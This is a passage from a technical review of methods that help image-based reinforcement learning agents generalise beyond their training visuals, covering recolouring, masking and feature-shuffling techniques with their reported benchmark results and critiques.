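The last column of the table measures whether the network computes similar features for similar moments of the game, whatever the background. People played the level on the training background and on unseen ones, and Lee and colleagues passed the recorded images through each agent's network. For each image $i$ from the recording on the training background, they found the image with the closest features in a recording on another background, and then the image in the first recording whose features were closest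 to that one's. If this last image is $k$, then image $i$ is *cycle-consistent* when $|i-k| \le 1$, meaning that the search returned to the same moment or an adjacent one.

In a stricter version, the search passes through two other recordings, in both orders, before returning to the first. On this measure, plain training scored 4.4% and the full method scored 43.3%. When features line up in this way, the policy can treat a jump over a pit in the desert like the same jump on the seabed.

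High cycle-consistency does not mean that the network has discarded the background. Suppose that a new background adds the same vector $c$ to the features of every image, at right angles to the directions that encode progress through the level. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the progress features of two images, the squared distance between the images is

$$\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert^2 + \lVert c\rVert^2.$$

The second term is the same for every candidate, so it does not change which one is the closest match. Cycle-consistency could reach 100% even if the features still encoded the background.

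Lee and colleagues also made saliency maps and measured their entropy, which is higher when the highlighted areas are more spread out. Entropy rose from 2.77 on the training background to 3.54 on unseen ones for the plain agent, but only from 2.28 to 2.44 for the randomised agent. This fits the other results, though saliency maps have the limits seen in *Pong*.

### More levels, a maze and a robot arm

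In a larger version of the test, the agents trained on 500 *CoinRun* levels drawn with half of the game's backgrounds, floors, characters and obstacles, then played 1,000 different levels drawn with the other half. Agents trained using random convolution with feature matching succeeded in 58.7% of the new levels, compared with 39.8% for those trained using cutout. The random layer worked less well deeper inside the network than at the input, so the benefit seems to depend on changing local details of the picture, not just on adding noise.

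*DeepMind Lab* is a first-person, three-dimensional environment. The agent had 90 seconds to collect as many objects as it could, each worth ten points, in a small maze, and the test changed the walls and floors. In the robot task, a simulated arm had to lift a block, and the test changed the appearance of the table and the block.

Lee and colleagues also compared their method with *domain randomisation*, in which a simulator draws the training scene in several styles. In the maze, an agent trained with random filters on one style scored 358, while plain agents scored 55 after training on one style and 218 after training on 16. (The paper's introduction attributes the 55 to cutout, but its results table attributes it to plain PPO.) With the robot arm, an agent trained with random filters scored 357, while plain agents scored 59 after training on one style and 169 after training on 25.

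These scores are again averages of three runs, and some varied widely between runs. The domain-randomised robot score of 169 has a standard deviation of 156, so at least one run probably went very badly. The advantage over training on a single style is much clearer than the advantage over domain randomisation in general, because a few dozen styles are a small sample of those a simulator can render.

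### When the task depends on colour

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that random convolution would fail if an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones that had the same shape but a different colour. An agent should still be able to match coloured keys to coloured doors, because one filter recolours a key and its door in the same way.

They then tested a *CoinRun* level with gold coins to collect and silver coins to avoid, and the randomised agents did well, even on new backgrounds. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents could use other factors, such as the location of the coins. The coins never moved, so their location was itself a shortcut. If the agents relied on location, making colour unreliable had pushed them from the feature that defined the task to one that happened to accompany it, as in the two-input example when noise falls on the true input. Swapping the gold and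 silver coins would have revealed this, which changing the backgrounds could not do.

### Why strong distortion upsets value learning

Many agents learn a *value function* $Q(o,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ after observing $o$. They train it towards a target built from the reward $r$ and the network's own estimate for the next observation $o'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{tgt}}(o', a').$$

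Here $\gamma$, slightly below 1, is the discount on later rewards, and $Q_{\text{tgt}}$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q$.

In value learning, a network computes the label $y$ from the next image $o'$, so recolouring $o'$ changes the label too, whereas a photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog" after recolouring. The same step of a game then has a different target each time training revisits it, and the errors feed into later targets through the copied network. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identified this as one of two causes of instability. The other is over-regularisation. If the network cannot yet fit the values of so many varied images, the distorted ones dominate its updates and make its estimates for clean images worse too.

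Their method, SVEA, computes $y$ from the clean next image and trains the network to predict this one target from both a clean and a distorted view of the current image:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(o,a)-y)^2 + (Q(\tau(o),a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the distortion. The part of the agent that chooses actions, called the actor, trains only on clean images. It shares its image-processing layers (the encoder) with the value function, and is supposed to inherit their robustness. The idea is close to Igl and colleagues' selective noise injection.

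Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ, a value-learning agent that shifts its training images by a few pixels. They tested both with six stronger distortions on each of five simulated control tasks, and SVEA learned from less experience in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ could match SVEA by averaging over several distorted copies of each image, which supports the noisy-target explanation, but this took about six times as long to run.

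The table compares the approaches on a simulated robot arm. It gives success rates, averaged over five runs, in training and across 25 test scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

| Training method | Reach a mark (training, test) | Follow a moving mark (training, test) | Push a cube (training, test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ, small shifts only | 1.00, 0.60 | 1.00, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.26 |
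| DrQ with random convolution throughout | 0.59, 0.77 | 0.60, 0.89 | 0.13, 0.12 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 1.00, 0.89 | 1.00, 0.96 | 0.72, 0.48 |

With random convolution throughout, DrQ did better in the test scenes than in the training scene on two of the tasks. Hansen and colleagues suspect this happened because it trained only on distorted images and so never properly learned the clean scene. On the hardest task, pushing a cube, DrQ learned almost nothing. SVEA kept most of the training performance and gained the most in the test scenes.

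### Rotated and shifted images

SVEA works only if the actor inherits robustness from the shared encoder. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why it may not. First, rotating or shifting the image changes the grid of features that a convolutional encoder produces, and an actor trained on clean images has never received such a grid. Second, even with recolouring, the later layers of the value function can satisfy the training objective by compensating for the distortion, and the actor does not share those layers.

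Their method, SADA, therefore trains the actor on distorted images too, but evaluates its actions using value estimates from clean ones. It trains the value function the same way SVEA does. Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents on a mixture of recolourings, blended photographs, rotations and shifts, then tested them on six control tasks with five runs each. The scores below are averages out of a maximum of 1,000.

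| Method | Rotated or shifted views | New colours or video backgrounds | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ without strong distortion | 184 | 322 | 253 |
| DrQ with distortion everywhere | 217 | 246 | 231 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 | 380 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 | 674 |
| SADA, distorting only the actor's images | 655 | 432 | 543 |

Distorting everything left the overall average slightly below that of DrQ without strong distortion. SADA used the same distortions and scored almost three times as high, so the difference comes from where in training it applies them. The last row supports the explanation of SVEA's weakness, since the actor needs to be trained directly on rotated views, and training the value function on them helps it little with those views.

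SADA did not score highest on every test. On a task in which a simulated cheetah runs, with mild colour changes, it scored 252, while DrQ without strong distortion scored 341. Training on upside-down images of the cheetah seems not to have helped on that test.

### Removing frequencies instead of regions

Cutout can cover the object that the agent has to control. *Spectrum Random Masking for Generalization in Image-based Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing part of the image's frequency spectrum instead. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour, and the high ones describe edges and fine texture. The method arranges the frequencies with the lowest at the centre, sets a randomly chosen ring to zero, and transforms the result back into an image. It does this to half of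 the training batches.

Every frequency contributes to the whole picture, so deleting a few frequencies blurs or alters the scene without removing an object from it. The method should therefore be a poor choice against a local cue like Sonic's scoreboard, because the digits would usually remain legible.

Huang and colleagues added the method to DrQ and to two versions of SVEA, one with random convolution and one with *random overlay*, which blends each image with an unrelated photograph. The scores are averages over five tasks and five runs.

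| Training method | Strong colour changes | Video background | Harder video background |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| DrQ with spectrum masking | 833 | 754 | 227 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 688 | 361 |
| The same with spectrum masking | 935 | 855 | 438 |
| SVEA with random overlay | 889 | 848 | 468 |
| The same with spectrum masking | 911 | 896 | 581 |

Spectrum masking improved every average, even in DrQ, which applies it to the targets as well. The masking may be too mild to do much damage there, since the rings are narrow and half of the batches are unmasked. Masking a random ring worked better than always masking the same one.

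### Tests that resemble the training distortion

Random convolution and random overlay do equally well on new colours in this table, but random overlay does much better on video backgrounds. Random overlay mixes training images with photographs, so the agent has already seen something like a video behind the robot. Huang and colleagues argue that random convolution does worse because it mainly changes the lower frequencies of an image, which prepares the agent less well for scenes with different fine detail. In the original SVEA experiments, random convolution scored below DrQ on two of the five tasks with video backgrounds (612 against 682, and 795 against 873), though the differences were within the spread between runs.

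The same holds for SADA, which Almuzairee and colleagues trained on rotations, shifts, recolourings and overlays, then tested on rotations, shifts, new colours and videos. Its scores show that the distortions caused the improvement, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle kinds of change that were not in its training.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used a different kind of change, altering each pixel very slightly in the direction that made the agent's preferred action less likely. On the one-level game, success fell from 100% to 61.5% for plain agents and to 88.0% for randomised ones. The relative losses for plain and randomised agents were 19.5% and 15.3% with 500 levels, and 53.6% and 50.0% in the maze. Training on random recolouring therefore gave little protection against this attack, except in the one-level game.

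### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The distortions have hardly changed. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) still applies either random overlay or random convolution to each batch, with equal probability, and uses SVEA as one of its baselines. More of the new work concerns agents that plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts the next representation from the current one and an action. Such an agent makes several predictions in a row before it acts, each based on the last, so a small error caused by an unfamiliar background can grow at every step.

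*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying only a small shift to half of each batch, and a shift followed by random overlay to the other half. The world model has to use either version to predict the representation of the next image, which is only lightly shifted. The targets are almost clean, as in SVEA, but the model has to match them along a whole chain of predictions. A second loss keeps the representations of the two versions close together.

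They also retested the older methods with ten runs each and seven kinds of visual change, whereas most earlier papers had used two kinds. On the control tasks, DrQ-v2 (a later version of DrQ) averaged 626, SVEA 726, spectrum masking 752 and VIGOR 778. The older methods therefore still help, but by smaller margins than in the original colour tests, and VIGOR scores 3.4% higher than spectrum masking, which is four years older. The differences are larger on simulated robot manipulation, where the averages were 41, 83, 92 and 132, in the same order. Much of VIGOR's lead there comes from a minority of good results, since its average falls to 59 without the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

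Newer methods can also do less well when retested. *Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2025; conference copyright 2023) trained a world model to match lightly and heavily distorted views of the same image. It reported an average improvement of 117% over earlier methods on control tasks with video backgrounds, based on three runs. In Park and colleagues' wider test, the method averaged 624, about the same as the 635 averaged by DreamerV3, a later world-model agent without this kind of training.

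Indiscriminate distortion still hurts performance. When Park and colleagues applied random overlay to the whole batch, the score was 48% of VIGOR's on two control tasks and 62% on two manipulation tasks. With only small shifts, it was 83% on the control tasks and 47% on the manipulation tasks. Too much distortion therefore did more harm than too little on the control tasks, while the reverse was true on the manipulation tasks.

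Park and colleagues' agent still achieved strong results on three tasks when they replaced random overlay with random convolution or spectrum masking. They conclude that consistent predictions, rather than the particular distortion, make the agent robust. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the choice among these distortions matters less than how the training uses them, because all of these agents trained with some strong distortion, and random overlay still did better than random convolution.

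Even that claim covers only changes in appearance. VIGOR still struggles when the camera rotates, which its training does not simulate. SADA's agents trained on rotated images and handled them far better than SVEA's agents did.

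## Experiments that hide part of the observation

Unlike recolouring, which leaves every object in view, hiding part of an image forces the agent to act without that part or work out what it contained. Researchers have hidden random patches, whole objects and entire frames. One experiment hid most of what the agent would have seen and trained it on reward alone.

### Observational dropout

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, asked whether an agent would learn to predict its surroundings if it needed predictions to earn reward but had no training in making them. At each step, the agent receives the real observation with probability $p$, the *peek probability*. Otherwise it receives a substitute from a second network, the world model. If $o_t$ is the real observation, $a_t$ the action and $x_t$ what the policy receives, then

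$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} o_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p,\\ M(x_t, a_t) & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

The policy cannot tell real observations from the world model's predictions. When several observations in a row are hidden, the world model $M$ works from its own earlier output, so its errors build up until the next real observation. The reward always comes from the real environment.

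No loss compares the model's output with the observation it replaced. Freeman and colleagues trained both networks together with a population-based form of REINFORCE, which tries many slightly different sets of weights and moves towards those that received more reward. The world model therefore improves only in ways that raise reward, and it can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect reward.

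A model of the environment can be very wrong and still be useful. For example, when a cart has to keep a pole upright, the pole's motion near the vertical follows a linear equation with a few coefficients. Even if a model uses random values for those coefficients, a control rule that steadies the modeled pole will often steady the real one, because a wide range of rules works.

### Swinging up a pole

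In a harder version of the task, the agent has to swing the pole up, then slow it down and balance it. Agents solved this with a peek probability of 10%, or an average of 9 hidden steps between real observations. With 5%, or an average of 19 hidden steps, they solved it about half the time.

Freeman and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the learned world models and ran them in the real task. Peek probabilities of about 3–5% produced the best models for this. Even the most successful new policies swung the real pole up but balanced it only for a while. In one world model, the pole came to rest at a slight tilt. The original agent needed the model for the swing but had little need for accuracy during balancing, because balancing is easy and an occasional look at the real pole corrects any drift.

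For comparison, they trained an ordinary model to predict the next observation, using data from an agent learning the task. Policies trained inside this model did worse than those trained inside the best model of the same size learned from reward. When they made the ordinary model ten times wider, the difference disappeared. Learning from reward may therefore help mainly when a network is too small to model everything, because it directs the network's limited capacity to what the task needs.

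### Apples and fires

The second task takes place on a 12-by-12 grid, where the agent collects apples, avoids fires and sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. When it moves right, everything in view shifts one cell to the left and a new column appears. A perfect world model would copy 20 of the 25 cells and guess the other five.

A convolutional world model, which applies one small rule at every cell, did consistently better than a fully connected one with almost nine times as many weights. But a typical convolutional model, trained with a peek probability of 75%, had learned to shift the view only for moves down or right. For the other directions, its output did not reliably match the next view, though the agent could still do its task.

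The fully connected models produced output with no recognisable relation to the next view, although their agents did almost as well. Freeman and colleagues compare this output to the memory of a recurrent network, which a policy can use even if a person can't interpret it. An agent that copes with missing observations may therefore not have reconstructed them.

### Driving with most frames missing

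The third task is a car-racing game on randomly generated tracks. The agent could still drive when observational dropout hid 70% of the frames. Its world model predicted small movements of the car relative to the road. It also tried to predict the next bend, but sometimes predicted a bend that wasn't there, which lasted until the next real frame. The model tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a bend was in view.

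To test whether the model had learned useful features, they froze it and trained a linear policy on the outputs of its ten hidden units. The average score was highest for models trained with a peek probability of about 40%. A linear policy can do very little processing, so the ten outputs must already have contained much of the information needed to drive.

Reward did not shape how the frames were compressed in this experiment, however. The agent received each frame as 16 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The team had trained it beforehand on frames from a car driving at random. The world model could use only the information the autoencoder had kept.

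### Why the best models appear where performance starts to fall

With a peek probability near 100%, the policy almost never receives the world model's output. A good model and a useless one then earn the same reward, so training can't use reward to improve the model. With a peek probability near zero, the agent loses track of its surroundings so badly that a slightly better model rarely helps. Between these extremes, a better model earns more reward. Training can start to correct the model's errors at the point where they begin to reduce reward, which is also where performance starts to fall.

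This point depends on how predictable the environment is. The pole follows fixed equations, and the best models of it came from training with roughly 19 to 32 hidden steps between observations. In the racing game, where the road ahead is random, the best average came with about 1.5 hidden steps. In the grid world, where every move reveals cells the agent has not seen, the most accurate models came from a peek probability near 50%, or one hidden step. A step covers a different amount of time in each task, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

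None of the three tasks contained a deliberate shortcut. Observational dropout might not remove one, because it hides the shortcut and the relevant feature together. While both are hidden, the agent relies on whichever is easier to predict. In *Sonic*, the clock would probably be easier, because it advances at a constant rate while enemies move in more complicated ways. A world model could predict the clock through the hidden frames more accurately than the enemies' movements, which would give the agent more reason to rely on the clock.

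### Adding a reconstruction loss

Learning to fill gaps from reward alone is slow. The pole experiment ran 384 sets of weights for 16 attempts each in each of 10,000 rounds, about 61 million attempts in total. Reward gives no direct information about what a hidden frame contained, whereas a reconstruction loss supplies it at every step.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mask-based Latent Reconstruction for Reinforcement Learning*, take 16 consecutive observations and divide them into blocks, typically 10 by 10 pixels and eight steps long. They hide half of the blocks at random. An encoder turns each masked observation into a representation, and a small decoder uses these representations and the agent's actions to predict the representations of the complete observations. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for observation $i$ and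 $\bar{y}_i$ the target, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \cos(\hat{y}_i, \bar{y}_i).$$

Training adds this to the usual reinforcement learning loss. The masks serve only the extra loss, and the agent itself acts on complete images.

On six simulated control tasks, the loss raised the average score after 100,000 steps from 617 to 773, out of a maximum of 1,000. After 500,000 steps, it raised the score only from 856 to 897, so the benefit is mostly faster learning. In a separate comparison with five runs per method, Yu and colleagues varied what they hid and what the network had to recover.

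| What training hides | What the network recovers | Average of six tasks | Running cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 614 | 438 |
| All of some observations | Representation | 689 | 443 |
| Separate patches in each observation | Representation | 727 | 449 |
| Blocks lasting several steps | Pixels | 647 | 346 |
| Blocks lasting several steps | Representation | 767 | 495 |

Reconstructing pixels gave only about a fifth of the improvement that reconstructing representations did, and on the cheetah task it scored lower than training without any reconstruction. Hiding too little of the observation lets the network fill the gaps from neighbouring pixels without learning much about the scene, while hiding too much leaves it little information for filling them.

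After this training, the representations of a masked image and its original had cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.87 on the two tasks tested, compared with 0.37 and 0.25 without the extra loss. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations are more informative. But the loss trains the representations to be similar, and they can be similar whether they describe the cheetah or the floor behind it.

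### Hiding features instead of pixels

A random patch can completely cover a small object, such as a block. In *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022) first pass the complete image through a few convolutional layers, which spread each detail into neighbouring features, and then hide 75% of those features. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the image from the rest. It can often recover the block because some information about it has spread to the visible features.

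The autoencoder also predicts the reward. A separate world model learns to predict how the autoencoder's representations change as the robot acts. On 50 simulated manipulation tasks, agents trained this way succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 67.9% for DreamerV2, a world-model agent that trains a single network both to redraw images and to predict changes.

The two agents differ in more than masking, so this comparison does not isolate its effect. Seo and colleagues tested the parts separately on three of the tasks. Hiding features worked better than hiding pixel patches, and hiding 75% worked better than hiding 25%, 50% or 90%. Removing the reward prediction greatly reduced performance, so being able to redraw the image evidently did not guarantee a useful representation for the task.

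In another task, a robot arm had to reach a red block while blue and orange blocks lay nearby. The autoencoder reconstructed all the blocks, but the world model's predictions tracked the red one and omitted the others. Irrelevant detail therefore entered the representation without carrying over into the predictions. This evidence comes from visual inspection of predicted frames, so the world model may still have encoded the other blocks.

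### The cost of redrawing the background

A decoder that has to redraw the whole image has to redraw the background too. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*. They trained Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV2, to make a simulated cheetah run in front of a plain or a complex background, using networks of half, normal and double size. With the plain background, size made little difference, so even the smallest network could represent the cheetah. With the complex background, all three did much worse, though larger networks did better than smaller ones. The cheetah was the same in both versions, so the background must have used up the extra capacity.

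Dreamer's encoder receives the whole image, but the argument also applies to masked images if the decoder has to restore the background. The pixel result of Yu and colleagues is consistent with this, even though their control tasks had no distracting videos.

Dreamer already predicts the reward, so reward prediction does not solve the problem. It could not simply replace reconstruction either. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward. The position of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next action may require the position of every limb.

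Their solution is to use two models. The task model has to predict the reward, while training pushes the distractor model to hold no information about the reward. Each draws its own version of the image, and a learned mask $m$ combines the two:

$$\hat{o} = m \odot \hat{o}_{\text{task}} + (1-m) \odot \hat{o}_{\text{distractor}}.$$

The distractor model can represent the background, leaving the task model to represent the cheetah. The policy uses only the task model. The method beat Dreamer and the other methods tested on control tasks with video backgrounds. It also did well on background videos not used in training, but performed worse when the agent was trained with random noise and tested with real videos.

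Fu and colleagues assume that the irrelevant part of the image is unrelated to reward, and the division works only if this is true. The assumption holds for a video playing behind a cheetah but not for Sonic's clock, which tracks the progress that earns reward. The two-model method would therefore tend to put the clock in the task model. Critics of reconstruction usually object that it wastes capacity, and a method can fix that while still letting the agent rely on a shortcut.

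### Reconstructing less

Predicting representations, as Yu and colleagues do, reduces the waste because the network doesn't have to reconstruct every background pixel. Some waste remains because the targets come from a copy of the same encoder and can include any background detail the encoder has kept. The method also helped less in Atari games with rapidly changing scenes. The score rose from 554 to 3,410 in *Qbert* but fell from 28,236 to 24,633 in *Crazy Climber*. Yu and colleagues suggest that neighbouring regions in such games are less related, which makes the hidden parts hard to predict from the visible ones. Individual scores are uncertain because each game had only three runs.

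Contrastive learning, a variation on this approach, trains the network to match related views and tell them apart from others instead of predicting a particular target. *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies* (2025) combines it with masking. In indoor flights with changed textures and lights switching on and off, the method produced smooth, successful paths, while CURL, an earlier contrastive method, often failed. The newer method also uses guidance from an "oracle", so it is unclear from these flights how much the masking contributed.

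Other methods keep only what the reward requires. Observational dropout trains its world model on reward alone. *DeGuV* learns which pixels to hide by minimising the error in the agent's value estimates. *DeGuV* argues that distractions don't affect the best possible values, so the same objective can teach the agent both to act and to erase distractions. That holds for distractions unrelated to future reward, but the objective gives the agent no incentive to hide a clock that predicts future reward throughout training.

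*Segment to Focus* (2026) uses information from outside the reward to train latent action models, which take video without action labels and infer what action led from one frame to the next. If the background moves, the inferred action may describe the background. The method uses segmentation, which outlines objects in an image, to decide which pixels count in the reconstruction loss. The network still receives the background, but predicting it does not lower the loss. An earlier method, LAPO-Slots, masks the input instead. Masking the loss is safer in that a bad outline removes nothing from the network's input, though it can still leave a relevant object out of the loss. The paper therefore tests the method with occluded objects and imperfect outlines.

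### Details that matter later

It can be a mistake for an agent to discard details it doesn't yet need to earn reward, because some become useful later. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which an agent sees a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds, and is then rewarded for choosing the matching square from four.

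Their agent stored representations in an external memory and had to reconstruct its observations from them. It learned to choose the right square. A comparable agent with a memory but no reconstruction loss did worse, and one without an external memory did only slightly better than chance. The agent gets no reward for the colour when it first sees it, so a reconstruction loss trains it to encode the colour much more directly than reward does. The agent can then retrieve the colour from memory when it needs it.

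This experiment hid nothing from the agent, so it supports reconstruction rather than masking. The square was also easy to see, and a task with a busy background might have given the opposite result. Reconstruction is most useful when the designer can't predict which details will matter, but it also preserves the largest number of irrelevant details in those cases.

### Hiding whole objects

The clearest evidence that masking can weaken a shortcut comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions and receives no reward. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) begins with an experiment in *Pong*. A policy trained on ordinary images did badly when the researchers covered the score, because it had learned to predict the expert's actions partly from the score. When they trained a policy with the score covered,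 it played well whether or not the score was visible.

The paper's method, OREO, does not require anyone to know in advance that the score is the problem. It first trains an autoencoder that divides each image into a grid of cells and gives each cell one of 512 codes. Cells showing similar things, such as the paddles or the score, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, OREO hides each code with a probability of one half and removes every cell that has a hidden code.

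Removing matching cells together makes it much more likely that an object disappears completely. Suppose the score occupies six cells with the same code, and OREO drops each code with probability one half. OREO then hides the whole score in half of the images. Ordinary dropout, which removes each cell independently, hides all six cells in only about one image in 64 at the same rate. In the rest, the part that remains may be enough to reveal the score.

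The researchers tested this on 27 Atari games after adding a deliberate shortcut, a number in the corner of the screen showing the previous action. Experts often repeat an action, so the number predicts the expert's next action well. But when the trained agent plays, the number shows the agent's own last action, and following it makes the agent repeat its mistakes. The table gives averages over eight runs. In the last two columns, 0 is random play and 100 is human performance.

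| Training method | *Pong* score | Mean over 27 games | Median over 27 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 3.2 | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| Dropout of single cells | 10.2 | 79.0 | 47.4 |
| Dropout of neighbouring cells (DropBlock) | 11.5 | 91.7 | 49.8 |
| Cutout | 6.8 | 69.5 | 42.0 |
| Random shifts | −0.1 | 88.1 | 47.6 |
| OREO | 14.2 | 105.6 | 51.2 |

OREO did best in 15 of the 27 games. Its advantage over DropBlock is large in the mean but only 1.4 points in the median, so a minority of games probably accounts for much of the mean advantage. OREO did worse than plain imitation in a few games, including *Asterix*, where the score fell from 292 to 181. Cutout scored below plain imitation on average, perhaps because a randomly placed rectangle often misses the number and sometimes covers something important.

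The linear theory gives little reason to expect this success, because hiding a feature and its copy equally often favours neither. Hiding objects probably helps because the number is easier to learn from than the game itself, so plain imitation learns too little about the game. When the number is missing from half the images, the policy has to learn from the other objects as well, though it may still use the number when visible. The paper describes the aim as making the policy attend to all objects evenly, which is a weaker goal than making it ignore the shortcut.

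OREO's autoencoder has to reconstruct the score and the added number. This would waste capacity if the agent only needed a compact representation, but it is useful here because it gives them codes, and OREO can only hide features that have codes.

*TransMASK* (2026) masks the representation that a robot's policy receives, so that the policy does not learn to depend on clutter in the demonstrations. In simulated picking, pushing and rotating tasks, it consistently outperformed the other methods in the familiar scene. The researchers also moved the robot to a different table and varied the lighting, but that comparison is uneven because two of the competing methods had trained on demonstrations from both scenes.

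*MaskVLA* (2026) uses visual masking to stop a vision-language-action model from memorising the paths in its training data. Such a model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Each of the four test tasks had an easy version and a hard version, which randomly varied the lighting and added distracting objects. The method came first in six of the eight tests and second in the other two. The largest improvement came in stacking three bowls, where the starting positions vary most and a memorised path is least useful.

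## Experiments that shuffle the observation

Shuffling an image changes only where things appear, so it should weaken a policy that relies on exact positions, such as one that has memorised the layouts of its training levels. Some researchers shuffle only during training, others build agents that ignore the order of their inputs, and others reward a model for reassembling a scrambled image.

### Swapping neighbouring features

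*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) introduces CLOP (channel-consistent local permutation), which shuffles the grid of features from the last convolutional layer during training. CLOP visits the cells in random order and, with probability $\alpha$, swaps each one with a randomly chosen direct neighbour. It does not shuffle the grid at test time.

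The table follows one pass over a grid of six cells, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first line shows the starting grid.

| Cell visited | Neighbour picked | Swap? | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | A B C | D E F |
| Top middle | Top right | Yes | A C B | D E F |
| Bottom right | Bottom middle | No | A C B | D E F |
| Top left | Bottom left | No | A C B | D E F |
| Top right | Bottom right | Yes | A C F | D E B |
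| Bottom middle | Bottom left | No | A C F | D E B |
| Bottom left | Top left | Yes | D C F | A E B |

B moved two steps in two swaps, while E stayed where it was. Each letter stands for a cell's whole list of numbers, so a swap keeps the numbers that describe an enemy together.

The share of cells that move is larger than $\alpha$, because a cell can also move when CLOP visits one of its neighbours. For a cell with four neighbours, the probability that no swap touches it is

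$$(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{4}\right)^4,$$

which is about 51% for $\alpha = 0.3$ and 8% for $\alpha = 0.8$.

Bertoin and Rachelson shuffle features instead of pixels because the deepest features can describe whole objects. Swapping two cells in a map of these features is like moving an object slightly, so if jumping was the right action before the swap, it probably still is afterwards. Swapping neighbouring pixels would mostly roughen the object's outline. They also expect most swaps to be harmless, since most of a typical game image is irrelevant to the task.

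On three games, CLOP helped less when placed earlier in the network. Lee and colleagues found the opposite for random convolution, which worked best at the input. The two results are compatible, because random convolution changes colours and textures, which the pixels contain directly, while moving an object requires a cell that describes the object.

CLOP shuffles only the features that the policy uses to choose actions. The value estimates come from unshuffled features, much as SVEA computes its targets from clean images. Bertoin and Rachelson argue that overfitted value estimates do no harm in PPO, which uses them only for states the agent has just visited.

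### Moving features compared with deleting them

Bertoin and Rachelson compared moving features with deleting them by training a small classifier on one collection of handwritten digits, MNIST, and testing it on another, USPS. The plain classifier classified 81.6% of the USPS digits correctly. Deleting features with dropout lowered this to 77.7%, while moving them with CLOP raised it to 91.2%. Each figure is an average of 20 runs, and all three versions scored at least 99.7% on the training digits. CLOP may have done better because the strokes in the two collections sit in slightly different places, and local swaps imitate that kind of variation.

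CLOP helps more when there is less training data. On a set of photographs of ten dog breeds, it raised test accuracy from 51.2% to 71.9%. On the full ImageNet dataset, which is far larger and more varied, accuracy rose only from 71.6% to 71.75%.

### Results on Procgen

For the main test, Bertoin and Rachelson trained agents for 25 million steps on each of the 16 Procgen games, following the usual protocol of training on 200 levels and testing on the full range of levels. The table gives average test returns for eight of the games, including the largest gains and two of the three losses. RAD trains on ordinary distorted images, and IBAC-SNI is Igl and colleagues' information bottleneck with selective noise injection. IDAAC uses separate networks for the policy and the value estimates, and trains the policy's features so that they do not reveal which of two frames came first. That should remove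 much of the information a clock provides.

| Game | Plain PPO | Random convolution with feature matching | IBAC-SNI | RAD | IDAAC | CLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Dodgeball | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Leaper | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| StarPilot | 36.1 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 33.4 | 37.0 | 40.9 |
| CoinRun | 9.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
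| Maze | 5.1 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Ninja | 6.5 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 23.3 | 5.4 |

CLOP had the highest score in 7 of the 16 games. Two other methods, mixreg and UCB-DraC, did not come first in any. Some of the baseline figures look doubtful. In the game *Heist*, IBAC-SNI supposedly scored 9.8 on the full range of levels but only 4.8 on its training levels. It would be very surprising for an agent to do twice as well on mostly unfamiliar levels. Bertoin and Rachelson took the training-level figures from earlier papers.

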